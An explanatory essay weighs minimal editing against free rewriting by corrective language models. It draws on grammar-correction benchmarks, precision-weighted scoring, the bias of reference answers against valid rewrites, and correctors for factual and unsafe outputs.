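# Should a corrective model edit minimally or rewrite freely?

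## Corrective models and the choice they face

A corrective model, or corrector, is a language model that receives a finished text and returns a corrected version. The text may come from a person, but more often it comes from another language model, called the upstream model. The upstream model drafts an answer to the user's query, the corrector receives both the query and the draft, and the user gets the corrector's version. Developers use correctors to remove false statements, insults, dangerous instructions, program bugs and grammar mistakes.

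Anyone who builds a corrective model has to decide how much it may change. It could alter only the faulty words, use the draft as raw material for a new text, or match the size of the change to the size of the fault. A draft with one fault usually contains a good deal that is right, so a model that changes a lot risks spoiling something. If it changes very little, it may leave part of the fault behind.

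### Correction as oversight

The arrangement has a compact mathematical form, due to Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*. Write x for the query, y₀ for the draft and y for the final text. Then, in slightly simplified notation,

p(y | x) = Σ g(y₀ | x) · c(y | y₀, x)

where g is the upstream model, c is the corrector, and the sum runs over every draft the upstream model might produce. In practice nobody computes the sum. The upstream model produces one draft, the corrector revises it, and the corrector can then revise its own revision as often as the operator likes.

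The term c depends only on the query and the draft, so an operator can put a corrector behind an upstream model that is available only through a paid API. The corrector can also be small. Welleck and colleagues paired a corrector of 1.3 billion parameters with versions of GPT-3 that have roughly 175 billion. The reasoning is that a corrector only has to close the gap between the draft and a good answer, not solve the whole task. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) make the same argument in *Aligner* for correcting unsafe replies.

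A corrector can also be retrained or swapped without changing the upstream model. This is useful because rules about acceptable output differ between countries and companies, and they change. If the upstream model has been trained to follow the rules, changing them means training it again, which may weaken its other abilities. In *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS*, Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026) train a separate corrector for each of six kinds of harm, including profanity, social bias and violence. A small classifier, called a router, picks the corrector that fits the draft. Adding or removing a corrector requires only a little retraining of the router.

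Campbell and colleagues point out that a separate corrector usually needs a separate detector to trigger it, that the operator has to keep several models running, and that the corrector must process a long conversation from the beginning because it cannot reuse the upstream model's stored computations. Their remedy is to build correctors as small add-ons to the upstream model's weights. This saves the computation, but it works only for an operator who has those weights, so it loses the advantage of needing only the upstream model's output.

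A corrector that works on finished text is also limited in what it can oversee. If an AI agent has already deleted a file, revising its closing message will not bring the file back. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) therefore checks an agent's proposed actions before they run, as well as its prose.

### Keep, patch, rewrite or withhold

There are four things a corrector can do with a draft.

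A corrective model can keep the text, returning it unchanged because no edit is warranted. This is called abstention. (In research on question answering, the same word describes a model that declines to answer, which is nearly the opposite.) Some data formats record keeping as a decision. *The BEA-2019 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction* (Bryant, Felice and colleagues, 2019) released annotated essays for a competition in grammar correction. In these essays, the label "noop" marks a sentence that an annotator read and judged to need no change.

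A corrective model can patch the draft, replacing particular words and leaving the others. *MemMend* (Shi and Li, 2026) applies a strict version of this to assistants that answer questions about a user's past conversations. Its editor returns either KEEP or EDIT. An EDIT consists of one to three pairs, each giving a string from the draft and its replacement, along with pointers to the stored conversations that justify the change. An ordinary program then checks that each quoted string occurs exactly once in the draft, that the strings do not overlap, and that the pointers lead to real records. If the proposal fails twice, the draft is left unchanged. The program cannot verify that the records support the new words, but it does guarantee that everything outside the quoted strings stays the same.

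A corrective model can rewrite the draft, producing a new text that may use the original but need not keep any of its wording. In one of the procedures in *RAIL Guard*, for example, an evaluator scores the draft from 0 to 10 on eight qualities, including safety, privacy and reliability. If the draft falls below a threshold, a safety-tuned model receives the scores and explanations and writes a new version. The evaluator then scores that version, and the process continues for up to three rounds.

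Or it can withhold the draft, so that the user gets a refusal, an error message or nothing. Many deployed safety filters can only keep or withhold a draft. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a safety system for AI agents, checks the reply just before it reaches the user and either delivers or blocks it. Verma and colleagues object that blocking discards the good parts of the output along with the bad, and leaves the operator to start again with no information about what went wrong.

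Systems can mix these actions. *Carolina Guide* (2026), an assistant for questions about academic policy, corrects minor violations in a draft and rejects the draft for major ones. In Shi and Li's full pipeline, an earlier stage may replace an answer with a refusal if the question rests on a false premise. The editor then keeps or patches the answer. Whole-answer rewriting is the competing method in their experiments.

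### One sentence, two corrections

Suppose an upstream model produces this:

> The Eiffel Tower, finished in 1899, is 330 metres tall and was built for a World's Fair.

The date is wrong, since workers finished the tower in 1889. The rest is right. The smallest repair changes one digit:

> The Eiffel Tower, finished in 1889, is 330 metres tall and was built for a World's Fair.

This is a minimal edit, the smallest change that removes the fault and leaves everything else as it was. A free rewrite might come out like this:

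> Completed in 1889, the Eiffel Tower was built for a World's Fair.

The rewrite also fixes the date and reads well, perhaps better than the original, but it drops the height, which was correct. This is over-editing, which means changing text that was not at fault. (Researchers in grammar and translation call it overcorrection.) A reader who never saw the draft could not tell that a true fact was missing. The other two actions do worse on this sentence. Keeping the sentence passes on the false date, and withholding it removes two true facts along with the false one.

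Edit distance measures the difference as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein introduced it in 1965, and the most common version, which counts single characters, is named after him. The one-digit repair has an edit distance of 1, because it replaces a 9 with an 8.

Edit distance can also be counted in words. The repair is still one edit, since it substitutes one word, "1889", for another. The rewrite takes 10 edits if capitals and punctuation do not count. The shortest sequence deletes "The Eiffel Tower" from the front (3), substitutes "completed" for "finished" (1), substitutes the year (1), and turns "is 330 metres tall and" into "the Eiffel Tower" with three substitutions and two deletions (5). Moving the tower's name to the middle of the sentence takes many edits because edit distance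 has no operation for moving text. Counted in characters, the rewrite takes at least 23 edits, since it is 23 characters shorter than the draft and each missing character requires a deletion.

Preservation is how much of the original's wording or meaning survives the correction. Edit distance is one way to measure how much of the wording survives. Other measures adjust that distance for the length of the text or compare meanings instead.

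A corrective model can keep its edits small without using a patching format. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) is a system that revises a model's factual claims to match web evidence. It prompts a model to identify the span that needs changing and then write out the whole passage again. It discards any revision that differs from the current text by more than 50 characters or by more than half the original's length.

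### Where the question arose

Researchers in grammar correction have long debated this question. They recognise two standards, which Karpo and Chernodub (2026) compare in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*. Minimal-edit correction fixes grammar, spelling and punctuation but otherwise preserves the writer's phrasing, while fluency correction allows restructuring until the text sounds native. Teachers have reason to prefer minimal edits, because learners need to recognise their own sentences in the corrected ones. A similar task in translation is post-editing, in which a person or a program corrects a machine translation instead of translating from scratch. In *Giving the Old a Fresh Spin*, Deoghare, Kanojia and Bhattacharyya (2025) treat minimal editing as the main principle of post-editing and over-correction as the usual failure.

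Work on factual correction gave a new reason to measure how much of the original text an editor keeps. Gao and colleagues observe that if editors were scored only on whether evidence supports their output, one could get a perfect score by replacing the text with any document it had retrieved, since a document always supports itself. They therefore score preservation alongside support. Repairing a program can also mean keeping most of its lines. In one example from Welleck and colleagues, a short program should report how many hours someone spends grooming her dogs in a month but reports minutes. Their corrector keeps the first two lines of arithmetic and adds a division by 60. Verma and colleagues name this kind of code self-repair as a forerunner of their own work, together with Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises and revises its own outputs. Correctors for unsafe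 replies brought the question of how much to change into alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The fault in an unsafe reply may be a single slur or the purpose of the entire answer.

### Counting right, wrong and missed edits

Grammar correction also supplied the scores. An annotator marks the edits a text needs, and a program compares them with the edits the corrector made. Precision is the share of the corrector's edits that are right. Recall is the share of the needed edits that the corrector made:

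precision P = right / (right + wrong)

recall R = right / (right + missed)

A single score has to weigh one against the other. Ng, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *The CoNLL-2013 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction*, ranked competing systems by F1, which weights the two equally: F1 = 2PR / (P + R). For the next year's competition Ng, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *The CoNLL-2014 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction*, switched to F0.5, which gives precision more weight:

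F0.5 = (1 + 0.5²) × P × R / (0.5² × P + R)

Their reason was that people stop trusting a grammar checker that proposes bad changes, so a wrong edit does more damage than a missed error.

Both papers use a learner's sentence that begins "There is no a doubt, tracking system has brought many benefits". The annotator changed "a doubt" to "doubt", "system" to "systems", and "has" to "have". The first row below is the organisers' example, and the other two extend it.

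| What the corrector does | Right | Wrong | Missed | P | R | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes "a doubt" only | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Fixes "a doubt", swaps "benefits" for "advantages" | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Makes all three repairs and three needless changes | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The third corrector scores higher than the first on F1 but lower on F0.5, even though the first left two errors uncorrected. Choosing a score therefore already involves a judgment about how freely a corrector should edit.

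Under the rules Bryant and colleagues describe, an edit counts as right only if it covers exactly the words an annotator marked and replaces them with exactly the annotator's words. A harmless synonym is therefore wrong unless an annotator also chose it. To soften this, they collected five sets of annotations for each test sentence, and the scorer uses whichever set gives the system the best score. On the Eiffel Tower sentence, the one-digit repair gets 1 on every measure. If each changed word counts as one edit, the rewrite has one right edit out of ten, so its recall is 1, its precision is 0.1 and its F0.5 is about 0.12. (Real scorers group neighbouring changes, so the exact figure would differ.) The lost height and the swap of "completed" for "finished" both count as wrong edits, though only the first loses information.

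A corrector can also find a real error but correct it wrongly, for example by changing an incorrect 1899 to 1887, which is also incorrect. *Detection is the central problem in real-word spelling correction* (2014) classifies this as a miscorrection and counts it twice, as a wrong edit, which lowers precision, and as an unrepaired error, which lowers recall. The same scheme has a class for correct text that the corrector leaves alone. Neither precision nor recall includes this class, so leaving a correct sentence unchanged does not raise a corrector's F0.5 score. Accuracy, the share of all items that end up right, does include it, but a corrector that never edits anything will also score well on accuracy if most of the text was already correct.

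## The case for editing as little as possible

### Helping writers say what they meant

The oldest argument for minimal edits comes from people who mark learners' essays. In 2003 Diane Nicholls described how annotators should correct the Cambridge Learner Corpus, a large collection of learners' English. Davis, Caines and colleagues (2024) summarise her reasoning in *Prompting open-source and commercial language models for grammatical error correction*. A correction should help learners say what they were trying to say. Telling them to say something else may discourage them, and it teaches them to avoid an error instead of correcting it.

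HLT Magazine, a publication for language teachers, shows how an annotator corrected the sentence "It depends of the weather". The annotator types the wrong word, "of", and the right word, "on", side by side, between two copies of a code meaning that a preposition needs replacing. This shows a learner that "depend" takes "on". The rewrite "The weather will decide" is also correct English, but it has no preposition, so a learner who received it would probably go on writing "depends of".

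The practice spread to automatic correction through the data. Instructors at the National University of Singapore corrected 1,414 student essays in a similar style, recording where each error began and ended and what should replace it. These essays became the training data for the CoNLL-2014 competition. The BEA-2019 competition used part of the Cambridge corpus and added essays from Write & Improve, a website that gives learners automatic feedback. Bryant, Qorib and colleagues (2022) remark in their survey, *Grammatical Error Correction*, that a grammatical error is surprisingly hard to define. In practice, an error was whatever the annotators had corrected, and they mostly made the smallest change that gave an error-free text with the same apparent meaning.

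Annotators of the CoNLL-2014 data also had a label for unclear meaning, which they used instead of guessing what the writer meant. Ng and colleagues illustrate it with "Genetic disease has a close relationship with the born gene", which nobody can correct without asking the writer. About 2.6% of the errors in the training essays have this label.

On a teaching website, learners can do the rewriting themselves, and a corrector that rewrote their first version would do the exercise for them. *The Write & Improve Corpus 2024* (2024) collects essays by 766 users who received feedback on their errors and then submitted new versions. It contains more than 23,000 essays in 5,050 sets, an average of between four and five versions per set.

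The best objection is that a sentence often doesn't reveal what its writer meant. The survey by Bryant and colleagues discusses changing "I like the ice cream" to "I like ice cream". The edit is right if the writer meant ice cream in general. If she was comparing two desserts on a menu, the original was correct and the edit changed her meaning. Small edits give a corrector fewer chances to misread the writer, but even deleting one word can change what a sentence means.

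### What a wrong edit costs

CoNLL-2014 and BEA-2019 both ranked systems by F0.5. Beyond the worry about users' trust, teaching gives another reason to avoid wrong corrections. Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* that incorrect feedback can mislead students about the rules. A learner is badly placed to reject a wrong correction, whereas a missed error leaves her no worse off than before.

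People usually describe F0.5 as giving precision twice the weight of recall. Counted in edits, the preference is stronger. The formula can be rearranged as

F0.5 = 1.25 × right / (1.25 × right + wrong + 0.25 × missed)

Each wrong edit adds 1 to the denominator of F0.5 and each missed error adds 0.25, so a wrong edit weighs four times as much. On a large test set, one more edit raises the expected score only if its chance of matching an annotator's edit exceeds 0.8 times the current score. A corrector with an F0.5 of 0.70 should therefore make an edit only if it is more than 56% likely to match. Under F1 the threshold is half the current score, so for a corrector with an F1 of 0.70 it would be 35%.

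Many of the edits counted as wrong aren't wrong, which weakens the case for this policy. Labib and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on corrected essays and collected 1,730 of its edits that differed from the annotator's. Two other language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, compared each edit with the annotator's version, and two people decided the cases where the models disagreed. GPT-4o's edit was judged better in 36% of cases, the annotator's in 26%, and the two equally good in 38%.

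Annotators also overlook errors. Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz (2025), in *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, asked Llama 3 70b only to restore normal spacing in the annotators' corrected sentences. In the BEA-2019 development set, the model also changed the wording of 284 sentences. The researchers checked these by hand and judged 81% of the changes necessary. They estimate that at least 5% of the corrected sentences in that set still contained mistakes.

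So the benchmarks exaggerate over-editing, perhaps by a lot. I would not read the GPT-4o result as a defence of free rewriting, though.

The model was trained on minimally edited essays, and its judges assessed whether each edit was good English, not whether the learner's sentence had needed a change there.

### Over-editing in 2023 and since

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, researchers noticed how strongly language models over-edit. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a Highly Fluent Grammatical Error Correction System?*, asked ChatGPT to correct errors while keeping the original sentence structure as far as possible. On the BEA-2019 test its recall was 0.71 and its precision 0.32, so about two out of three of its edits matched no annotator's edit. T5 large, an older model they trained for grammar correction, had almost the same recall (0.67) and a precision of 0.73. Three postgraduate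 students then compared the outputs of four systems on 150 sentences from CoNLL-2014. They rated ChatGPT the most fluent and found that it left the fewest errors uncorrected but over-corrected the most.

Coyne, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Grammatical Error Correction*, found the same pattern, even though they instructed the models to copy any sentence that had no errors. GPT-4 scored an F0.5 of 0.53 on BEA-2019, against 0.73 for an older specialised system. But on 100 BEA-2019 sentences, crowdworkers rated GPT-4's versions higher than the human annotators' versions, with averages of 0.79 and 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1.

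But the crowdworkers had not written the sentences, so they could only guess whether a correction kept the meaning. One learner wrote that driving a car is more convenient "than travelling by car". GPT-4 changed the second "car" to "public transportation", which is probably what the learner meant but appears nowhere in the sentence. Raters gave this version 9 out of 10 and the annotator's more cautious one 4. Another learner wrote "If the film doesn't arrive on time, it immediately." The annotator left this sentence unchanged, while GPT-3.5 added "will be cancelled" and GPT-4 added "will be shown", which contradict each other.

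Staruch and colleagues attribute over-editing to how developers train language models. Pre-training rewards a model for producing likely text, and learners' phrasing is often unlikely even when it is grammatical. Training to follow instructions then gives the model more freedom to rephrase.

More capable models still over-edit. In September 2026, Karpo and Chernodub gave seven models a plain prompt to fix grammar and spelling and to copy sentences that had no errors, and all seven over-edited. On CoNLL-2014, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1-Pro each scored an F0.5 of 0.48, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 0.61. ChatGPT had scored 0.50 on the same test in 2023 with Fang and colleagues' simplest prompt, although that prompt did ask it to preserve the sentence structure. The companies have since replaced these 2026 models with newer ones.

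Models have become better at following requests for more careful editing. With detailed instructions about which edits to make, Gemini 3.1-Pro scored within 0.004 of the best fine-tuned single model on BEA-2019. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, reduce over-editing by having a model correct each sentence several times and selecting edits by majority vote. Over-editing now looks more like a default that developers can change than a limit on what the models can do.

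The concern about learners also persists. *Accurate but Natural?* (2026), which examines 3,830 short texts by Japanese pupils aged 14 to 16, warns that a language model can lose the learner's original structure by rewriting more than necessary. It also describes the same models as useful for helping learners sound natural, and suggests that careful prompts can achieve this while preserving the learner's structure.

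### When the corrector is the weaker model

The second argument applies even if nobody cares about the author's wording. Spotting a fault is often easier than writing the text that contains it. A small model with access to an encyclopedia could find a wrong date in a stronger model's essay, even if it could never have written the essay itself. Correcting only the date keeps the rest of the essay intact, whereas rewriting the essay would replace the stronger model's prose and reasoning with the small model's.

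Suppose a draft has 20 sentences, one of them wrong, and the corrector has a 5% chance of introducing an error into any correct sentence it rewrites. Rewriting all 20 will introduce 0.95 new errors on average, which almost cancels the repair. A corrector that rewrites only the wrong sentence puts none of the other 19 at risk.

*PAFT* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from program repair. A Java program goes through a list of options and should skip any that the user has not switched on, but a bug makes it stop at the first such option. The repair is to replace "break" with "continue". DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a fairly small model, instead rewrote the condition, moved a neighbouring statement and altered a comment, and its version failed the tests. The researchers chose this case to motivate their own method, so it shows how the failure happens but not how often.

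The evidence from grammar correction is indirect, since the upstream writer is a person. A language model is the stronger party in that it usually writes better English than a learner, but only the learner knows what the sentence was meant to say. Fang and colleagues' results also fit the argument, because ChatGPT was good at finding errors but poor at limiting its edits to them. This evidence doesn't test the case that matters most here, a weak model correcting a strong one.

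The main objection is that a corrector too weak to rewrite a passage may also be too weak to fix it with small edits. Labib and colleagues found that fine-tuned GPT-4o corrected 96% of spelling errors but only 41% of wrongly chosen nouns and 48% of wrongly chosen verbs. Choosing the right noun depends on the meaning of the passage, and so do many factual and safety corrections.

Some faults also need several changes at once. Ng and colleagues give the example "Social network plays a role in providing and also filtering information". Changing "network" to "networks" is correct, but it makes "plays" wrong, so the corrector must also change the verb. In an argument or a calculation, correcting one number can invalidate everything that follows from it. A weak corrector might fix the number and leave the old conclusion unchanged. The argument from competence is therefore strongest for isolated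 faults, and it is much weaker when the corrector is the better writer and knows the facts.

### Changes that a person can check

A reviewer can read three edits faster than they can compare two full texts. Yang and colleagues make this argument for software, where programmers inspect a patch before accepting it. In one example, DeepSeek-Coder, after ordinary fine-tuning, repaired a faulty loop and passed the tests, but it also added a check for empty values that the bug did not require. The extra check may be harmless, but someone still has to work out why it is there and whether it affects anything else.

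A list of edits also serves as a log. The format used in the grammar competitions records each edit's position, error type, replacement and annotator. With this record and the original text, a reviewer can undo any edit separately. If a corrector proposes three independent edits, the reviewer can choose among eight versions of the text. In practice, a reviewer often has to accept or reject a rewrite as a whole.

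A program can compare a rewrite with the draft and list the differences, but those differences tend to depend on one another. Accepting five of the ten word changes in the rewritten Eiffel Tower sentence would probably leave nonsense. Short corrections can have the same problem. Bryant and colleagues note in their survey that annotators may record the change from "has eating" to "was eaten" as one edit or as two. If they record two, a reviewer who accepts only the first gets "was eating", and one who accepts only the second gets "has eaten". Both are grammatical, but neither means "was eaten", so a useful list has to group the changes that belong together.

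The more serious weakness is that an edit's length is a poor guide to its importance. Replacing "break" with "continue" changes what the program does with every later option, and changing one word can determine whether the film is "cancelled" or "shown". A reviewer who expects small edits to be minor could approve either change without much thought, whereas a full rewrite at least makes it obvious that there is something to check.

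Readers may also assume that any text a corrector leaves untouched is correct, although the corrector may have missed an error or never looked for errors of that kind. This is an inference about how people read, and none of the grammar studies above tested it. If it is right, minimal edits could make a flawed text look more reliable than it is. An operator could reduce the risk by stating what the corrector checked, much as annotators do with the "noop" label.

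### Whose text it is

The last argument is that someone who signs an essay, a medical note or a legal letter is responsible for what it says. If a corrector fixes the spelling and one wrong date, the claims and reasoning are still the author's, but if it rewrites the text, she may be responsible for an emphasis or implication she never chose.

Minimal edits also help teachers. Davis and colleagues list automatic marking and profiling a learner's grammatical knowledge among the uses of grammar correction, and both depend on knowing which errors the learner made. Small edits show a teacher those errors, but a fluent rewrite mixes corrections with optional changes to wording.

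When the draft comes from another model, there is no personal voice to protect, but the operator still needs to know which model to fix when something goes wrong. If a user receives a dangerous instruction and the corrector only makes logged edits, the operator can see which model introduced it. An operator who stores both versions of a rewritten answer can also find this out, though it may be harder to trace a claim that the corrector has rephrased or merged with another.

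People can take responsibility for words they did not write, so the argument from responsibility does not establish that edits have to be small. Karpo and Chernodub disclose that they used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grammarly to draft, edit and proofread their paper. They reviewed the generated text and accept full responsibility for it. On this view, the author has to read and approve the final version. Small edits make that easier, so much of the argument from responsibility depends on the argument from review.

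An author may even prefer the rewrite. One learner in Coyne and colleagues' sample wrote of "a trip that I have recently been to and the place is Agra". The annotator's cautious correction kept the clumsy structure, and raters gave it 3.66 out of 10. They gave a 10 to GPT-4's version, "a recent trip I took to Agra". The learner would probably lose nothing by accepting GPT-4's version, unless she wanted to learn how to fix her own writing.

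## The case for rewriting freely

The learner who wrote about Agra may want good English more than a lesson in it, and so may most people who give a draft to an editor. Supporters of free rewriting start from that preference. They also argue that the usual scores undervalue rewrites, that some faults aren't confined to a particular passage, and that rewriting may remove faults nobody noticed.

### Fluency as the aim

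Sakaguchi, Napoles and colleagues argued in *Reassessing the Goals of Grammatical Error Correction* (2016) that a corrector should produce text that sounds natural to native speakers. They give the example "From this scope, social media has shorten our distance". Changing "shorten" to "shortened" makes the sentence grammatical, but hardly any native speaker would write it. Their fluent version is "From this perspective, social media has shortened the distance between us".

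Critics of the CoNLL-2014 competition accept that small, labelled corrections can help students. They object that the competition asked systems to correct whole sentences, as a proofreader would, but scored them against annotations in a format designed for teaching. Annotators who have to give every change an error code tend to look for faults that fit a code, such as a wrong tense, and pass over a sentence that merely sounds odd.

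To find out what readers prefer, Sakaguchi and colleagues collected eight new corrections for nearly all of the 1,312 sentences in the CoNLL-2014 test. Three experts (all co-authors) and 14 crowdworkers wrote them. For half of the corrections, they were told to make the fewest changes that would make the sentence grammatical. For the other half, they were told to change whatever was necessary for the sentence to read as if a native speaker had written it. Crowdworkers then ranked versions of 300 sentences and were told to mark down any that changed the meaning.

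| Version | Edits per sentence, roughly | Score from the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, fluency | 4 | 1.16 |
| Crowdworkers, fluency | 7 | 0.98 |
| Official CoNLL-2014 annotators | between 2 and 4 | 0.54 |
| Experts, minimal | 2 | 0.27 |
| Crowdworkers, minimal | 2 | −0.02 |
| Uncorrected | 0 | −2.93 |

Readers liked the crowdworkers' fluency rewrites about as much as the experts', although the crowdworkers changed the original text more freely. One learner wrote that some families may "feel hurt" on learning of "such genetic disorder running in their family". A crowdworker's version says relatives may "be concerned" about news of "familial genetic defectiveness". The rewrite is smoother, but it changes hurt to concern and sounds harsher about the family.

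Minimal edits ranked fourth and fifth, but on this scale the experts' minimal edits improved the text nearly four-fifths as much as their fluency edits did.

A year later, *JFLEG* (Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault, 2017) introduced a test set for the fluency standard. It has 1,511 sentences by English learners, each with four corrections by crowdworkers. One learner wrote of advertisers who create an "impression such well that people are drag to buy it". A minimal edit gives "an impression so well that people are dragged to buy it", which still sounds odd. The fluent correction is "such a good impression that people are compelled to buy it". JFLEG corrections have an average edit distance of 13 characters from the original, compared with 6 in the two minimal-edit collections that Napoles and colleagues examined.

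JFLEG supports a looser standard than CoNLL-2014, but a corrector that discarded the learner's wording would break JFLEG's rules too. JFLEG's annotators were asked for natural English, but they were also told that "your edits must be conservative" and that they should keep the original words and structure as far as possible. In a sample of 100 corrections, 69% contained a minimal edit and only 25% contained a fluency edit, such as a reordered clause.

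Napoles and colleagues also reported the main danger, which is changing the writer's meaning. Judges ranked a neural model from 2016 highest of the four systems tested, yet it changed the meaning of 15 of the 100 sentences the researchers examined. It turned a garbled complaint about an advertisement that led to an unplanned purchase into "First, please let me buy something bad". Language models have improved enormously since then, but the example shows how fluency can hide a failure. Readers can easily see that the learner's sentence is broken but may miss the error in a polished correction.

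### What readers prefer

Later comparisons mostly favour fluency as well. Davis and colleagues call two early comparisons tentative because each covered only 100 sentences. Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi (2024) ran a larger one in *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction*. Three native speakers compared the output of 12 systems, including GPT-3.5, with the experts' minimal and fluency edits from 2016. They ranked whole sentences and separately decided whether to accept each edit.

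The experts' fluency edits came first, GPT-3.5 second and the experts' minimal edits about fifth, whether annotators judged edits singly or ranked whole sentences. This held even though judging edits singly might seem to favour restraint, since needless changes stand out. In the whole-sentence rankings, the minimal edits achieved just over half of the fluency edits' improvement on the uncorrected text, a weaker result than in 2016.

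More recent evidence is closer to a tie. Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, asked GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.3 to choose between pairs of corrections, and told them that the amount of editing did not matter. The researchers kept 2,400 pairs on which all three models agreed. When the choice was between a rewrite and a minimal edit, the models chose the rewrite 601 times and the minimal edit 560 times. Human annotators chose the rewrite in 83% of the cases where they reached a consensus, but the published percentages imply only about a dozen such cases.

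These data also suggest that the model judges responded more to fluency than to faithfulness. Across the 2,400 pairs, they rated the winner as more fluent 91% of the time but as more faithful only 53% of the time. If people choose in a similar way, their preference for rewrites is good evidence about style but weak evidence about accuracy.

Preferring a rewrite as a whole doesn't justify every change in it. Karpo and Chernodub observe that much over-editing consists of swapped synonyms and rephrased clauses that add nothing. A reader who prefers a rewrite with ten changes might have been just as happy with three of them. The experts whose versions came first in both human rankings made only about four changes per sentence.

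### How reference answers penalise good rewrites

Rewrites get low scores even if readers like them. Supporters of free rewriting attribute this to the reference answers, which are annotators' corrections and cover only a tiny share of the valid ones.

Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, estimated how many different corrections a sentence can have. They asked crowdworkers to correct 52 sentences of up to 15 words, making only necessary changes. From how often the same corrections recurred, they estimated an average of 1,351 corrections per sentence, including ones that nobody in the sample had written. Most of these are rare, but other crowdworkers judged even the rarest ones valid 78% of the time.

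Choshen and Abend give the example "This is especially to people who are overseas", which lacks a word. One official annotator wrote "especially true for people" and the other "especially relevant to people". If a corrector writes "This matters especially to people who are overseas", the result is good English and probably what the learner meant, but it matches neither annotator, so the scorer counts one wrong edit and one missed error. Together they add 1.25 to the denominator of F0.5, whereas leaving the sentence broken adds only 0.25. None of the systems that Choshen and Abend examined supplied the missing word. Three changed "to" to "for", and most left the sentence alone.

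They express the general incentive as an inequality. Let d be the probability that a phrase the corrector suspects really is wrong, v the probability that the corrector can find a valid replacement, and k the probability that a valid replacement appears among the references. If credit depends only on matching a reference, a corrector does better to leave the phrase alone whenever

v × k < 1 − d

If a phrase is 80% likely to be wrong (d = 0.8), the corrector's replacement is 70% likely to be valid (v = 0.7), and the references include a valid replacement 25% of the time (k = 0.25), then changing the phrase has a 0.175 chance of earning credit and leaving it has a 0.2 chance. To maximise its score, the corrector should therefore leave a phrase that is probably wrong. If the references listed every valid answer, k would be 1 and the corrector should make the change, since 0.7 is greater than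 0.2. A score that favours precision discourages the change further because it adds a penalty for a failed attempt.

The systems of the time made too few changes, as this predicts. In the official corrections, 36 sentences have exactly six changed words, and no system changed six words in more than five sentences. Choshen and Abend also calculated that a perfect corrector, which always makes a valid correction and chooses among the valid ones as people do, would get an F0.5 of only 0.42 with two references per sentence. Two systems from 2016 scored higher.

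F0.5 is designed to favor cautious editing. That justifies a heavy penalty for wrong changes, but it doesn't justify counting valid changes as wrong.

Collecting more references has limited benefit. Sakaguchi and colleagues gathered ten fluency rewrites for each of 20 sentences, found that systems' scores levelled off after about four, and inferred that four references cover most possible changes. Choshen and Abend dispute this, arguing that scores level off because each remaining correction is too rare to affect them much, even though the rare corrections together make up a large share of what people write. They estimate that even with 20 references, a perfect corrector would exactly match one only about half the time. Fluency references make the problem worse, because a sentence has more fluent versions than minimal repairs.

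The bias is large enough to reverse a ranking. Kobayashi and colleagues tested ERRANT, a widely used program that extracts edits and scores them against references. Across 12 ordinary correction systems, its scores correlated at 0.70 with the human ranking based on edits. When GPT-3.5 and the experts' fluency edits were added, the correlation fell to −0.50. Ryu and colleagues found that ERRANT ranked the fluency edits last of 14, while people ranked them first. But it also ranked the experts' minimal edits 13th, while people ranked them fifth. So the bias also hurts careful minimal editors, and correcting it would not by itself show that rewriting is better.

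Large language models complicate the claim that such scores make models too cautious, since by default they edit too much. The scores now influence editing mainly through the developers who adapt these models. Goto and colleagues, for example, had each model correct a sentence eight times and chose separately for each benchmark how many votes an edit needed. The best thresholds for three models were six, seven and eight votes on BEA-2019, which has minimal references, but one, two and three on JFLEG. The method raised the F0.5 of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.69 on BEA-2019 but lowered it from 0.73 to 0.71 on JFLEG. How much restraint improves a score depends on who wrote the references and what instructions they were given.

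Newer scoring methods do without reference answers. Ryu and colleagues trained a model called SURE to score a correction by comparing it with the original sentence. It ranks the fluency edits first and GPT-3.5 second, as people do. This largely removes the bias against rewrites, but SURE is still weak at judging which of two corrections better preserves the meaning. On a separate dataset, it agreed with people's judgments 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, and 73% of the time when the human scores differed clearly. *Evaluation of really good grammatical error correction* (2023), a study of Swedish learners' texts, proposes having people edit each system's output until it reaches native level and measuring how much they change. That gives credit for any good correction, but it requires new human work for every system.

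### Faults with no single place to patch

A text can mislead even if every sentence in it is true and grammatical. Suppose a user who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks about headaches, and the draft recommends ibuprofen as cheap and effective without mentioning the risk of bleeding when people combine the two drugs. A corrector could add a warning at the end, but the answer would still open by recommending ibuprofen. A rewrite can start with the danger and suggest asking a pharmacist about alternatives.

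Minimal edits can also fail to repair a broken argument. A report might say that sales rose after an advertising campaign, that the campaign therefore caused the rise, and that the company should double its advertising budget. Changing "caused" to "may have caused" corrects the overstatement but leaves the recommendation unsupported. To repair the argument, the corrector has to reconsider everything that depended on the claim.

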